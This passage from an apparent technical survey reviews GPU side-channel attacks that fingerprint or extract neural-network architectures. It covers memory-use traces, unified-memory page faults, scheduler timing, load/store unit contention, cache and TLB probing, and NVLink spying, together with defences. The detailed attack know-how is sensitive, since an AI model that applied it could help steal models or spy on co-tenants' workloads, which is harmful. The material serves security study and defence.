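The experimental evidence that memory use can identify neural networks comes from small computers rather than data-centre GPUs. Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022), in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, attacked NVIDIA's Jetson devices, which run neural networks in products such as cameras and robots. A Jetson's CPU and GPU share main memory, so the total memory in use includes the GPU's share. Any user can read this total, along with the load on the CPU and GPU, using NVIDIA's tegrastats tool.

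The attacker needs a program on the victim's device, or a remote login, but no administrator rights. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the type of device and can buy one to collect training data. They also assumed that the device runs nothing but one neural network at a time, and that the network belongs to one of eight families of image-recognition models, including VGG, ResNet and DenseNet.

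On a Jetson Nano, the team recorded 400 runs from each model family. In each run, a program loaded an image and a model, then classified the image. The tool took a reading about every 1.6 milliseconds. The classifier used the middle 8 seconds of each recording and identified the right family 99 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was 98.3 percent with memory readings alone, 94.2 percent with GPU load alone, and 89.2 percent with CPU load alone.

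The researchers rescaled each memory trace so that its lowest reading became 0 and its highest 1, because the operating system's own memory use varies. This also removed the absolute sizes that the calculations above depend on, so the classifier could use only how memory use rose and fell over time. That was enough to separate the families. The classifier might have done even better with the absolute sizes, at least on a device where nothing else was running.

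Patwari and colleagues also tested versions of the models that the classifier had never seen. It had trained on ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet152, for example, and then had to recognise ResNet34 and ResNet101 as members of the same family. Only five of the eight families had such extra versions. The team then repeated the tests with an encryption program running in the background, and with models adapted to a different set of images:

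| Conditions on the Jetson Nano | Versions seen in training | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| No other program running | 99% | 87.2% |
| Encryption program working on 10 MB of data | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Encryption program working on 50 MB | 42.6% | 38.6% |
| Encryption program working on 100 MB | 16.9% | 21.4% |
| Models adapted to smaller images and ten labels | 71.7% | 82.4% |

With 100 MB of background work, the classifier was not much better than guessing. Patwari and colleagues consider this case unlikely because such a demanding program would slow the neural network down too much on a small device. It would be ordinary on a server, where one busy co-resident program can allocate and release far more than 100 MB. An attacker could train the classifier on noisy traces to make it more robust, but they left this for future work.

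The attack also worked on two other Jetson models, the Xavier NX and the TX2, after the team trained a new classifier for each. Using all the readings, the classifiers recognised versions from their training data 98.5 percent of the time on the Xavier NX and 98.9 percent on the TX2. For new versions, the figures were 79.8 and 95.6 percent respectively.

Knowing a model's family, even without its full design, can help an attacker prepare adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a model to misclassify them. These tend to work better when prepared on a similar model. The team's victim, DenseNet121, normally classified about 83 percent of images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 28 percent on adversarial examples prepared on DenseNet models, and to between 51 and 64 percent on those prepared on other families or mixtures. The DenseNet set included DenseNet121 itself,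 so some of the difference may come from using the exact model rather than just the right family.

It is unclear how well these results would carry over to a data-centre GPU. Every recorded run included loading the model, which causes large changes in memory use. A server may load a model once and then use it for weeks, so a spy that arrives later would miss those changes. Anwar and colleagues found on larger GPUs that some memory operations occur only with particular architectures, but they saw these operations by profiling the victim's own program, which shows much more than a neighbour can see if it can only query free memory.

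### Layers and page migration in unified memory

A different kind of memory measurement can reveal the order of layers. CUDA programs traditionally copy their data into GPU memory before they use it. With unified memory, the CPU and GPU share a single set of addresses, and data moves to the GPU in fixed-size blocks called pages only when a kernel first accesses it. If a kernel accesses a page that is not in GPU memory, the GPU reports a page fault to the driver on the host. The driver then makes the page available, copying its contents over PCI Express if the host's memory already holds data for it.

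*Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) found that different types of layer cause different page activity. It uses "Arch-hints" to mean hardware events that reveal something about a network's design. The three events specific to unified memory are time spent on page faults, time spent moving pages and the amount of data moved.

| Type of layer | Page faults | Data moved to the GPU |
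|---|---|---|
| Convolutional or fully connected | Yes, for the weights and the new output | Yes, the weights |
| Pooling or shortcut | Yes, for the new output | No |
| Batch normalisation or activation (such as ReLU) | No | No |

A shortcut carries data past one or more layers. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's results. Like activation layers, it causes no page faults because it works on the previous layer's output, which is already in GPU memory.

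For a convolutional layer, the amount of data moved was almost equal to the size of the filters:

filter size = input channels × filter width × filter height × output channels × 4 bytes

The weights of a convolutional layer with 512 input channels, 1,024 output channels and 3 by 3 filters take up 18 MiB. Swapping the channel counts gives the same size, so convolutional layers have the same ambiguity as dense ones.

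Wang and colleagues compared the hints by dividing each one's variation between layers by its variation between repeated runs. Writes to the L2 cache scored highest, at 873. The amount of data moved scored 437, and kernel running time scored only 17. Running time is usually a good clue to a layer's size, but in unified memory it also includes unpredictable waits for pages.

UMProbe, the attack built on these hints, first uses an LSTM to estimate each kernel's layer type, then applies a method from speech recognition to find the most likely sequence of layers. Hu, Liang and colleagues had used the same approach with readings from a GPU's memory and PCI Express connections in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019). They misidentified about 30 percent of kernels when they looked at each one in isolation, so they also used the surrounding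 kernels, as Leaky DNN does.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by counting the corrections needed to turn the predicted sequence into the true one:

accuracy = 1 − corrections ÷ number of layers in the true sequence

UMProbe's accuracy depends on how many layers must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct its prediction, so five corrections for a 100-layer network give 95 percent. On eight networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet101, accuracy was around 50 percent when UMProbe used only page-fault time or only the amount of data moved. Accuracy was about 95 percent when it combined all three page hints with L2 reads and writes, which help to separate batch normalisation from activation layers. The training data came from randomly generated networks, so UMProbe was not simply matching each network to a fixed list of known ones.

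Wang and colleagues, however, assumed an attacker with physical access who can monitor the PCI Express connection, rather than an ordinary neighbouring program. In their experiments, they imitated the readings with performance counters on the test machine instead of monitoring the connection. They cite earlier work in which such monitoring was about 98 percent accurate and cache spying about 90 percent accurate, so a real attacker would have noisier data than the counters provided. The attacker may also have to observe the model's first run, because once the weights are in GPU memory, later requests should not move them again unless the GPU runs short of space.

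Unified memory was also uncommon for neural networks when this work appeared. Wang and colleagues found no public versions of their test networks that used it, so they had to modify Darknet, the framework that runs them. Nazaraliyev and colleagues have since exploited page migration from software, without physical access, in an attack between MIG partitions of the GH200.

### How frameworks and inference servers hide allocations

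A spy that queries free memory can see only the memory a program requests from the driver. Most neural network programs leave these requests to a framework, which does not make one for every layer.

PyTorch requests large pieces of memory called segments and divides them into blocks for the program's data. According to PyTorch's *When does fragmentation occur in the CUDA caching allocator?* (2026), if an option called expandable segments is off, a program that needs between 1 and 10 MiB causes PyTorch to request a 20 MiB segment. Layers of 4, 6 and 8 MiB could all fit in one segment, and the spy would see a single drop of 20 MiB. Sizes are also inexact because PyTorch rounds the program's request up to a multiple of 512 bytes by default, and rounds again if it has to ask the driver for more memory (*A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator*, 2022).

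When a program no longer needs a block of memory, PyTorch keeps it for later use. In one of PyTorch's examples, a program releases a 32 MiB block and then requests two 16 MiB blocks, which PyTorch takes from the same segment. Free memory on the GPU stays the same throughout. Activations created and released during each inference request would therefore have little effect on free memory after the first few requests, because free memory mostly reflects the largest amount the program has needed so far.

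PyTorch does sometimes return memory to the driver. A post on its developer forum, *Understanding the difference between the caching behavior of cuda caching allocator and pluggable allocator*, describes a program that requests 70 GiB while PyTorch is holding about 60 GiB of unused memory. The request fails at first, so PyTorch releases the unused memory and tries again. According to PyTorch's documentation, a program can also call `empty_cache` to make unused memory available to other programs. In both cases the spy would see a large change in free memory, but the change combines many blocks and reveals little about any single layer.

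Large layers may still be visible while a model loads. In PyTorch's example, the 32 MiB block initially had a segment to itself, so a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 16-bit weights could reduce free memory by 32 MiB. A spy already running when the victim starts might be able to identify a series of large layers this way. PyTorch's allocator is designed for speed rather than secrecy, so it isn't guaranteed to hide them.

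Inference servers, the programs that run models for users, can hide much more. vLLM, a widely used server for language models, reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* gives the default share as 90 percent, which holds the weights, activations and KV cache. *What does gpu memory utilisation include?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, gives the example of 72 GB on an 80 GB GPU. A model with 16 GB of weights and one with 40 GB would both leave about 8 GB free, so total memory use would not distinguish them. The spy might still see the weights load before vLLM reserves the rest.

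As vLLM generates text, it stores keys and values in memory it has already reserved. Its PagedAttention method divides this KV cache into blocks of typically 16 tokens and assigns them to requests as needed, without allocating more memory through the driver. A text can therefore grow by thousands of tokens without changing the amount of free memory, which would otherwise reveal the text's length, although vLLM reserves the memory to improve performance and not to protect privacy.

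Some newer systems give up this fixed reservation so that several models can share a GPU more efficiently. *vAttention* (2024) allocates physical memory for the KV cache as the model runs. *Prism* (2025), which lets several language models share one GPU, reserves a large range of addresses for each model but adds physical memory only as needed, so each model's memory use grows and shrinks with its workload.

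Systems like these could make the growth of a KV cache visible to a neighbour again. How much the neighbour could learn would depend on the size of each step and on whether the system keeps spare memory ready or requests more from the driver each time. Nobody appears to have tested an attack on such a system.

### Limiting how often and how precisely programs can ask

Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested two limits on free-memory queries, both of which they had also proposed for counters. They restricted how often a program could query, rounded the answers to larger units, and tried both together. After each change, they retrained their classifier on the weakened readings so that it could adapt. All these tests used 50 websites, so guessing would be right 2 percent of the time.

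| Limit on free-memory queries | Precision in naming one of 50 websites |
|---|---|
| Two queries per second | About 40% |
| Answers in units of 8 MiB | About 7% |
| Answers in units of 4 MiB, with a limit on queries | About 4% |

Rounding worked better than slowing the queries down. The allocations for the Google and Amazon pages were no larger than about 5 MB, so rounding to units of 8 MiB hides most of them. With two queries per second, the spy misses individual allocations but still sees the page's total memory use.

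Neural networks use much more memory than web pages, so the same rounding would hide much less. A 32 MiB layer is four times as large as an 8 MiB unit. The spy could still tell a 16 GB model from a 14 GB one, and would know the larger model's size to within about 0.05 percent. If a KV cache grows by 128 KiB per token and the server requests memory as it needs it, a 1,000-token answer adds 125 MiB. With 8 MiB units, the spy could still estimate the answer's length to within about 64 tokens.

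A limit of two queries per second would do more to hide individual layers. If a 16 GB model takes ten seconds to load, the spy gets about 20 readings, and the victim loads about 800 MB between readings. That is about 24 layers of 32 MiB, so the spy could no longer see their order or individual sizes. The spy would still learn the model's total size, which may be enough to pick it from a short list. An answer that takes 25 seconds to generate would also give the spy about 50 readings, enough to track the answer's growth.

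For Jetson devices, Patwari and colleagues suggest restricting tegrastats to administrators or adding noise to its readings. Their tests suggest that noise can work, since a background program using 100 MB of memory reduced the classifier's accuracy almost to chance. But a program that creates noise by using memory and processing time would also slow down the protected neural network.

A complete ban on free-memory queries would leave other ways to estimate memory use. A program can estimate how much memory is free by requesting more and more until a request fails, although this is slow and could disrupt other programs. Song and colleagues used timing instead of memory queries to estimate how much host memory a program on another GPU was using.

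## Timing attacks on one shared GPU without counters

Restricting performance counters does not remove contention, so a spy can still detect it by timing its own kernels. The spy can also leave data in the cache and check later whether the victim has evicted it.

The restriction also works only if the spy can't replace the driver that enforces it. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) says the Leaky DNN attacker got around the restriction by installing an older driver in its own, separate virtual machine. Kim's team built an attack that doesn't use counters.

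### How the scheduler divides the GPU's time

Under time slicing, the driver keeps a list of the programs that have work waiting, and a hardware scheduler on the GPU gives each a turn. NVIDIA has not fully documented how long a turn lasts. Kim and colleagues worked it out with a single-threaded kernel that runs an empty loop, so it barely uses the caches or memory. They varied the length of the loop and ran it first alone, then alongside a program that repeatedly multiplied matrices for 1.8 milliseconds at a time.

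On an RTX 3080, a desktop GPU, loops shorter than 2.1 milliseconds took the same time whether or not the other program was running. Longer loops took about 2 milliseconds more when it was running, and further delays appeared in loops of 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 milliseconds. The team concluded that each program's turn on the GPU lasts at most about 2 milliseconds. A kernel that needs longer must wait while the other program takes a turn, which adds to its measured time.

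A program with less work to do has a shorter turn, and the attack measures this difference. The spy runs a loop of 2.5 milliseconds, which needs two turns, so one of the victim's turns falls in between:

measured time ≈ 2.5 ms + length of the victim's turn + 0.2 ms

The last term is the overhead of switching and measuring. The spy measures about 3.2 milliseconds if the victim runs for 0.5 milliseconds, and about 4.8 milliseconds if the victim uses a full turn of 2.1 milliseconds. Repeating the loop shows how the length of the victim's turns varies over time.

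The spy needs a clock that keeps running during the victim's turn. On NVIDIA's Ada Lovelace GPUs, the built-in clock counter stops while another program runs. Kim and colleagues instead used CUDA's timing events, which any program can use to measure its own performance. Their measurements include time spent waiting and have a resolution of 0.5 microseconds.

The spy's loop hardly uses the cache or memory, so dividing those resources between programs would not stop the attack. But the spy's readings are too coarse to show individual layers, because about 60 of the 34-microsecond kernels described earlier can run in one full turn, and the spy gets a single number for all of them.

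### Identifying a network during training

Kim and colleagues tested whether a spy could use these readings to identify which of 20 image-recognition networks a victim was training in PyTorch. Eight were versions of VGG, eight came from the ResNet family, and four were versions of ShuffleNet V2, which is designed to need little computation. The spy recorded one epoch, a single pass through the 4,000 training images. An LSTM then matched the recording to a network.

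The networks produced different repeating patterns. VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its pattern covered more readings. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-13 made the pattern longer still. The ShuffleNet versions had patterns of similar length, but the readings within them differed.

| GPU | F1 score, same training images | F1 score, different images |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 94.9% | 94.0% |
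| RTX 3080 | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| RTX 4090 | 95.8% | 94.4% |

The F1 score is the F-measure explained earlier, and random guessing would score about 5 percent. The right-hand column is closer to a real attack, because a spy is unlikely to have the victim's training images. Scores there are only slightly lower, so the pattern seems to depend mainly on the network.

The attack identifies a network from a fixed list of candidates, which is fingerprinting, although Kim and colleagues call it model recovery. They tested it only on image networks being trained on desktop GPUs, so the results don't show whether it would work on a language model answering requests on a data-centre GPU. *PolicySniff* (2026), which cites this attack, extends spying through a shared GPU to AI agents and tries to infer what it calls their policy states.

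It is also unclear how much data the attacker would have to collect beforehand, because Kim and colleagues describe their training set both as 100 recordings per network and as 20,000 in total, which would be 1,000 for each of the 20 networks.

Other programs on the GPU make the attack less reliable. The team tested this on the RTX 4090 by running one, two or three copies of a Rodinia benchmark program in the background. The attack worked best when the amount of background activity was the same as when the team had collected its training data:

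| Copies running when the spy's training data was collected | F1 with one copy during the attack | F1 with two | F1 with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 87.0% | 75.4% | 50.2% |
| Two | 69.5% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| Three | 61.9% | 78.3% | 87.8% |

The average of all nine scores is 73.7 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that a spy could check how busy the GPU is with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring tool, and adapt its attack, for example by choosing a classifier trained under similar conditions. That would probably help when the background activity is steady, but on a busy server, programs may start and stop within a single epoch. All the background programs in this test were also copies of the same benchmark.

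Each of the spy's readings uses 2.5 milliseconds of GPU time, so the victim's training would take noticeably longer during the attack. A victim who expects to share the GPU might not find this suspicious.

MPS prevents this attack between two CUDA programs because they run at the same time instead of taking turns. In the team's tests, the spy's loop was no slower when the matrix program ran alongside it under MPS. But MPS doesn't cover graphics programs, which still take turns with CUDA programs. The team could identify which of 200 websites Chrome was displaying, with an accuracy of 92.1 percent under ordinary time slicing and 93.6 percent with MPS enabled. MPS would therefore protect a neural network from this attack but not a browser, and it would expose the network to contention inside the SMs.

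### Contention in the load/store unit

Programs running under MPS can share an SM, and each SM has a load/store unit that handles almost all of its memory reads and writes. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) worked out how this unit behaves on the V100, A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs by timing individual reads while changing only the addresses.

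An SM runs threads in groups of 32 called warps, and one instruction can make all 32 threads read from memory at once. The SM first checks whether the data is in its L1 cache, which stores data in 128-byte lines. Four lookup circuits each check one line per cycle. The SM then fetches the data from 32 memory banks. If several threads need different words from the same bank, the bank serves them one at a time, and each additional word takes two cycles.

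For a read of four bytes per thread on the A100 or H100, when the data is already in the L1 cache, the total is:

cycles = 32 + (lines in the busiest lookup circuit − 1) + 2 × (words in the busiest bank − 1)

Suppose the threads read from 32 different lines and never need the same bank. If the lines are spread evenly across the lookup circuits, each circuit checks eight, and the read takes 32 + 7 = 39 cycles. If all 32 lines go to one circuit, the read takes 32 + 31 = 63 cycles.

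Han and Talbot timed reads of randomly chosen pairs of lines to find out how the GPU assigns lines to circuits. About a quarter of the pairs took one cycle longer, which meant both lines had gone to the same circuit. They used these pairs to calculate which bits of an address determine the circuit. The V100 and A100 follow a rule in an NVIDIA patent filed in 2012, while the H100 uses a different one.

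An SM's lookup circuits handle only one read instruction at a time, so a program that keeps them busy delays the reads of any other program on that SM. Han and Talbot used this delay to build a covert channel between two programs under MPS. The sender made slow reads to signal a one and did nothing to signal a zero, while the receiver timed its own reads. With a sender and receiver on every SM, the channel carried 20 megabits per second on the V100, 27 on the A100 and 44 on the H100, with fewer than 1 percent of bits wrong. A similar channel through the memory banks reached 29.3 megabits per second on the H100.

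These speeds are weak evidence of how well a program could spy on an unwilling victim. The traffic was spread across the H100's 132 SMs, so each carried only about a third of a megabit per second. The sender also chose the addresses that caused the longest delays, and both programs used the same clock to synchronize the start of each bit.

Han and Talbot recovered a secret key from AES, a standard encryption method, on all three GPUs, but they timed the encryption kernel directly, not from a neighbouring program. They did not attack a neural network. AES is also an easier target than a neural network because the addresses it reads can depend on the key. A dense layer reads all its weights in the same order whatever the input, so input values should have little effect on these delays. The layer's dimensions might still affect the delays, because they determine how many reads the layer makes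 and when.

An attacker can also use the unit to disrupt a neighbour. On the A100 and H100, a warp that always has another read ready can block a warp that started later on the same part of the SM. The later warp then completes only about one read every 32,768 cycles. A single attacking warp made one NVIDIA matrix multiplication 750 times slower on the A100, and another 563 times slower on the H100. Han and Talbot demonstrated this effect only as a way to disrupt other programs. Leaky DNN slowed its victim to get more readings, and a milder version of this effect might do the same.

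### Why restricting clocks is not a complete defence

A spy that measures delays needs a clock, so one possible defence is to make the available clocks less precise. They would have to be very imprecise to counter the scheduler attack, because the victim's turns can last up to about 2 milliseconds. A clock with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 200 times coarser than CUDA's timing events, could still distinguish about 20 lengths. Kim and colleagues expect that restricting these events would help, but that spies could find other ways to measure time.

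Cache attacks need much finer timing. On an RTX 3080 at full speed, a read from the L2 cache takes about 530 cycles, or a quarter of a microsecond. A coarse clock would make it hard to tell whether a single read found its data in the cache. WebGPU, a standard that lets web pages use the GPU, therefore restricts access to timers.

Giner et al. (2024) still timed the GPU's cache from a web page, using a GPU thread that counted continuously as a clock. They report in *Generic and Automated Drive-by GPU Cache Attacks from the Browser* that they recovered a complete AES key from an encryption service on the GPU in six minutes. Such a clock doesn't work for the scheduler attack, because the thread stops counting when another program takes its turn. Kim and colleagues also expect a browser's compiler to remove their empty loop, and they conclude that their attack isn't practical from a web page.

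Other cache attacks don't need a clock. *Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses the discard instruction, which NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere GPUs. The instruction deletes data from the L2 cache without first saving any changes to device memory.

Suppose device memory holds a 0, and the spy changes it to a 1. At first, the 1 is only in the cache. If the victim then runs and needs the space, the GPU saves the 1 to device memory before removing it from the cache. When the spy runs again, it discards any cached copy without saving it and reads the value again. The spy reads a 1 if the victim pushed the data out, or a 0 if the data stayed in the cache until the spy discarded it.

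At first, this test gave too little information because a typical victim used nearly every part of the cache during its turn. Zhang and colleagues therefore placed seven changed values in each cache set, which is a small group of cache locations. They then scored each set from 0 to 7 by counting how many of these values the victim had pushed out. The spy could monitor hundreds or thousands of sets at once.

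The spy must also detect when its turn has resumed. Zhang's team found a way to do this without a clock, because the GPU empties its L1 caches at every context switch. One SM keeps increasing a number, while the other SMs keep reading an old copy from their own L1 caches. When they read a new value, a switch must have taken place.

An attack can also be more reliable if it doesn't count clock cycles. An RTX 3080 can run at 210 to 2,100 megahertz, and a cache miss at about 550 megahertz takes roughly as many cycles as a hit at full speed. A spy that counts cycles could mistake one for the other, but comparing stored values avoids this error.

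The victims were a web browser and an on-screen keyboard. The spy identified which of 50 websites the browser visited with an average accuracy of 98.4 to 99.0 percent on the RTX 3060, 3080 and 4060. A classifier trained on one computer with an RTX 3080 was 97.7 percent accurate on another, but accuracy fell to 82.4 percent after a week of changes to the websites. The spy identified letters on the keyboard with 98.1 percent accuracy on the RTX 3080 and 67.7 percent on the RTX 4060, compared with 3.8 percent for guessing.

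A neural network might be harder to observe this way because, as with counts of cache misses, any layer larger than the RTX 3080's 5 MB L2 cache might produce the maximum score. Zhang and colleagues measured heavier use by changing the order in which the spy fills the cache, but they didn't test this on a neural network.

### Attacks between virtual machines

In all these experiments, the spy and victim ran on the same operating system. Cloud customers who share a GPU are more likely to have separate virtual machines, each with a vGPU. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) showed that spying is also possible between virtual machines, using an NVIDIA A10, a GPU commonly used for vGPU services.

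Virtual machines take turns on the GPU, so a spy can't measure contention that exists only while two programs run together. This would rule out Han and Talbot's covert channel. The spy must look for changes that remain after the victim's turn, and Jin and colleagues found them in the translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), which store recent translations of a program's virtual addresses into physical ones. The spy fills the buffers with translations for its own data, waits for the victim's turn, then times reads of that data to see which translations the victim displaced.

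The attack revealed hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2 and identified websites with up to 91 percent accuracy. Neither victim was a neural network, but TLBs may be more useful than caches for spying on large models, because each translation covers far more memory than a cache line. With CUDA's usual 2 MB pages, one entry in the A10's largest TLB covers 32 MB. A model that occupies 8 GB would need about 256 of the 2,048 entries, whereas its weights would replace everything in the 6 MB L2 cache many times over. A spy might therefore be able to estimate a model's size from the number of TLB entries it uses, though nobody appears to have tried this.

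The scheduler attack might also work between virtual machines. By default, vGPUs compete for available GPU time, so a victim's turns could vary in length with its workload. Operators can instead give each vGPU an equal or fixed share, which might make the turns less revealing. Kim and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

| Attack | How the programs shared the GPU | Between virtual machines? | NVIDIA's response |
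|---|---|---|---|
| Length of turns (Kim and colleagues) | Time slicing; with MPS, only against graphics programs | Not tested | Acknowledged it and recommended MIG or confidential computing |
| Load/store unit (Han and Talbot) | MPS | Not tested | None reported |
| Invalidate+Compare (Zhang and colleagues) | Time slicing, with MPS on or off | Suggested but not tested | Acknowledged the findings |
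| TLBs (Jin and colleagues) | vGPU | Yes | Decided it was not a bug, but said newer GPUs would isolate TLBs better |

### NVIDIA's advice and defences nobody has measured

NVIDIA told Kim's team that attacks like theirs are difficult to eliminate without a large loss of performance. It advised users with very sensitive work to use MIG or confidential computing so that untrusted programs don't share their GPU. MIG should stop the scheduler attack, because a spy in one partition can't observe turns in another. Han and Talbot say MIG also stops their slowdown attack, because it gives each tenant its own SMs. However, desktop GPUs like those in Kim's experiments don't offer MIG. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) also reports a side channel in how MIG divides the cache.

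Kim and colleagues also suggest making every turn the same length. This would hide the victim's workload only if the GPU stayed idle whenever a program finished early. A program that needed 0.5 milliseconds of a 2-millisecond turn would then waste three quarters of it. Detecting the spy might add less overhead, but existing detectors check for unusual cache activity, which the empty loop doesn't cause. A new detector could flag programs that repeatedly launch identical kernels that do almost nothing.

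To stop Invalidate+Compare, NVIDIA could disable the discard instruction. Zhang and colleagues warn that a compiler or driver check wouldn't be enough, because a spy could insert the instruction into its program afterwards. Disabling it in hardware would be more effective, but they don't know whether a firmware update could do that. Alternatively, they propose emptying the L2 cache at every context switch. They expect the slowdown to be limited because switches are typically milliseconds apart.

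Emptying and refilling the L2 cache each time the GPU switches programs would take roughly 1 percent of a 2-millisecond turn. An H200 has a 50 MB L2 cache and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second, so saving the whole cache would take about 10 microseconds, and refilling it another 10. The share would be higher if programs switched more often. Emptying the cache would not stop the scheduler attack, which doesn't depend on what the victim leaves there.

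## Spying from another GPU over the link between GPUs

NVIDIA's advice to keep untrusted programs off a sensitive GPU is less useful when NVLink joins that GPU to others. Large neural networks often need several GPUs, and NVLink lets these GPUs read and write each other's memory quickly. It also lets a program on one GPU affect what happens on another and measure how long it takes.

In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues published what they believed to be the first attack of this kind. They ran the spy and the victim on different GPUs in a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs. NVLink, the link between the GPUs, gave each one 160 GB per second of bandwidth, counting both directions, about five times what PCI Express offered at the time. The spy needed only an ordinary user account.

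### How a program can time another GPU's cache

A program on a DGX-1 can run on one GPU and store its data on a neighbouring one. The 2023 version of *Spy in the GPU-box* tested which of the two GPUs keeps a copy of that data in its L2 cache. A kernel on GPU 1 read data stored on GPU 0, and then a kernel on GPU 2 read the same data. GPU 2 had never read the data before, but received it as quickly as cached data, so the copy was evidently in GPU 0's L2 cache.

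Dutta and colleagues think NVIDIA chose this design because it is simpler. If every GPU kept its own copies, the hardware would have to update all of them whenever one changed. But the design also lets a spy fill part of the victim's L2 cache without running anything on the victim's GPU. The spy only has to store data on that GPU and read it over NVLink.

The spy can use a method called Prime+Probe to find out whether the victim has pushed the spy's data out of the cache, though it can't read the victim's data this way. The P100's 4 MB L2 cache has 2,048 sets, each with room for 16 lines of 128 bytes. The spy fills a set with 16 lines of its own, waits, then reads them again, timing each read. In the team's tests, a read over NVLink took about 630 cycles if the line was still in the cache and about 950 if it was not. One or more slow reads suggest that the victim has used the set.

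Checking a set by reading its 16 lines one after another takes the spy at least 16 × 630 = 10,080 cycles, or about 7 microseconds at the P100's usual clock speed of around 1.4 gigahertz. The spy can check several sets in parallel, but the more sets it watches, the less often it can check each one.

The spy also has to work out which of its addresses belong to the same set, because the GPU doesn't reveal this. The researchers did this by timing reads in advance. These groups usually stayed valid between runs, so the spy rarely had to repeat the step.

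In some ways, spying from another GPU is easier than spying from the same one. The spy doesn't have to get its threads onto the victim's SMs or wait its turn under time slicing. It can also store its measurements on its own GPU, where they don't disturb the cache it is watching. As a covert channel, the L2 cache carried 3.95 MB (about 32 megabits) per second, with 1.3 percent of bits wrong. That is close to the speed Han and Talbot reached between two programs on a single GPU.

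The same test with three GPUs showed that each GPU keeps address translations in its own TLBs, even for data stored elsewhere. The TLB attack that Jin and colleagues used between virtual machines therefore wouldn't work over NVLink on these GPUs.

### Memorygrams of six programs

The spy checks many cache sets repeatedly to build a memorygram, a record of which sets the victim appears to have used and when. Dutta and colleagues drew theirs as images, with time on the horizontal axis, cache sets on the vertical axis, and a yellow dot wherever the spy's data was missing from the cache. Neighbouring addresses within a page of memory go to neighbouring sets, so a program that reads steadily through a large array would tend to leave sloping lines, while one that keeps returning to a small table would leave horizontal ones.

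The team recorded memorygrams of six NVIDIA sample programs by watching 256 cache sets. The programs added vectors, multiplied matrices, counted values for a histogram, priced financial options, generated quasi-random numbers and computed a Walsh transform, a way of breaking down a signal. The researchers trained an image classifier on 150 memorygrams of each program, tuned it on another 150 and tested it on 1,200. It identified the right program in 99.91 percent of the 7,200 tests.

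Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. But there are only six programs, and they do very different things, so they are much easier to tell apart than 20 similar image networks. The experiment also ran on a quiet machine. Other programs on the victim's GPU would use the same cache and add their own dots.

Dutta and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reduce this noise by taking up the spare capacity of the victim's GPU so that no other program can start there. They acknowledge that this is harder when the victim isn't cooperating. The attacker would also have to run kernels on the victim's GPU, which gives up the main advantage of the attack.

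They see fingerprinting mainly as a first step. A spy could check each GPU in the server to find the one running a particular program, then study that program more closely.

### A preliminary test on a neural network

The researchers also tried to learn about a small PyTorch neural network while it trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer, between the inputs and the outputs, which they gave 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons. The spy watched 1,024 cache sets, half of the P100's total.

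The spy's average number of cache misses rose with the size of the layer. The weights in this table are calculated for the usual design, with 784 inputs (one for each pixel) and 10 outputs:

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Weights in the network | Average misses |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | About 51,000 | 5,653 |
| 128 | About 102,000 | 6,846 |
| 256 | About 203,000 | 8,744 |
| 512 | About 407,000 | 10,197 |

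Each doubling of the layer's size increased the misses by 17 to 28 percent. The largest network had eight times as many weights as the smallest but caused only 1.8 times as many misses. Many of the misses therefore probably came from work that doesn't depend on the layer's size, such as loading images.

Dutta and colleagues call this test preliminary. In the 2022 version, they write that they had limited time for revisions and show "only the principles of the attack". They did not train a classifier on these traces or report a success rate. They also don't say how much the number of misses varied between runs, which affects how precisely a spy could estimate an unknown size. Between 256 and 512 neurons, each extra neuron added fewer than six misses on average, so if two runs of the same network differed by 100 misses, the spy couldn't reliably tell 400 neurons from 415.

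The memorygram also showed when training moved from one epoch to the next. In one test, the researchers could tell by looking at it that the network had trained for two epochs.

This is weaker evidence than the 2018 counter-based attack provided. That attack estimated the size of an input layer across a much wider range, and its paper reported how often the estimates were right. The networks in the attack over the link were also tiny. At four bytes per weight, the largest takes up about 1.6 MB, so it fits in the P100's cache. With layers too big for the cache, the spy would have to rely on how long the misses lasted and their pattern over time.

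The team repeated the timing measurements on a server with V100 GPUs and concluded that the attack was possible there too, but carried out the attacks only on the P100. A newer GPU's larger cache would be harder to monitor. If the H200's 50 MB cache had sets of the same size, it would have about 25,000 of them, and a spy watching 1,024 would see about 4 percent of the cache, compared with half on the P100.

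### Contention on the link

Dutta's team predicted that NVLink itself might leak. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024), a short paper that shares several researchers with the earlier work, confirmed this on two V100 GPUs. The spy program copied data between the GPUs and timed each copy, which took longer when another program was using the link.

In the covert channel, the sender copied 1.25 MB between the GPUs to signal a one and did nothing to signal a zero. The receiver's own 256-byte copies took about 68,000 cycles on average when the sender was active and 28,000 when it wasn't. The channel carried 45.5 kilobits per second with 3.22 percent of bits wrong.

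The researchers then recorded traces of four programs from OpenMM, which simulates how molecules move. The traces looked different, but the researchers did not test whether a classifier could tell them apart, and left that to future work.

This kind of spy can detect a program only if the program sends data over NVLink. It would miss a neural network that runs entirely on one GPU, whereas a spy using Prime+Probe could still detect the network's use of the cache. A large language model split across several GPUs is more exposed, because the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results as they work through its layers.

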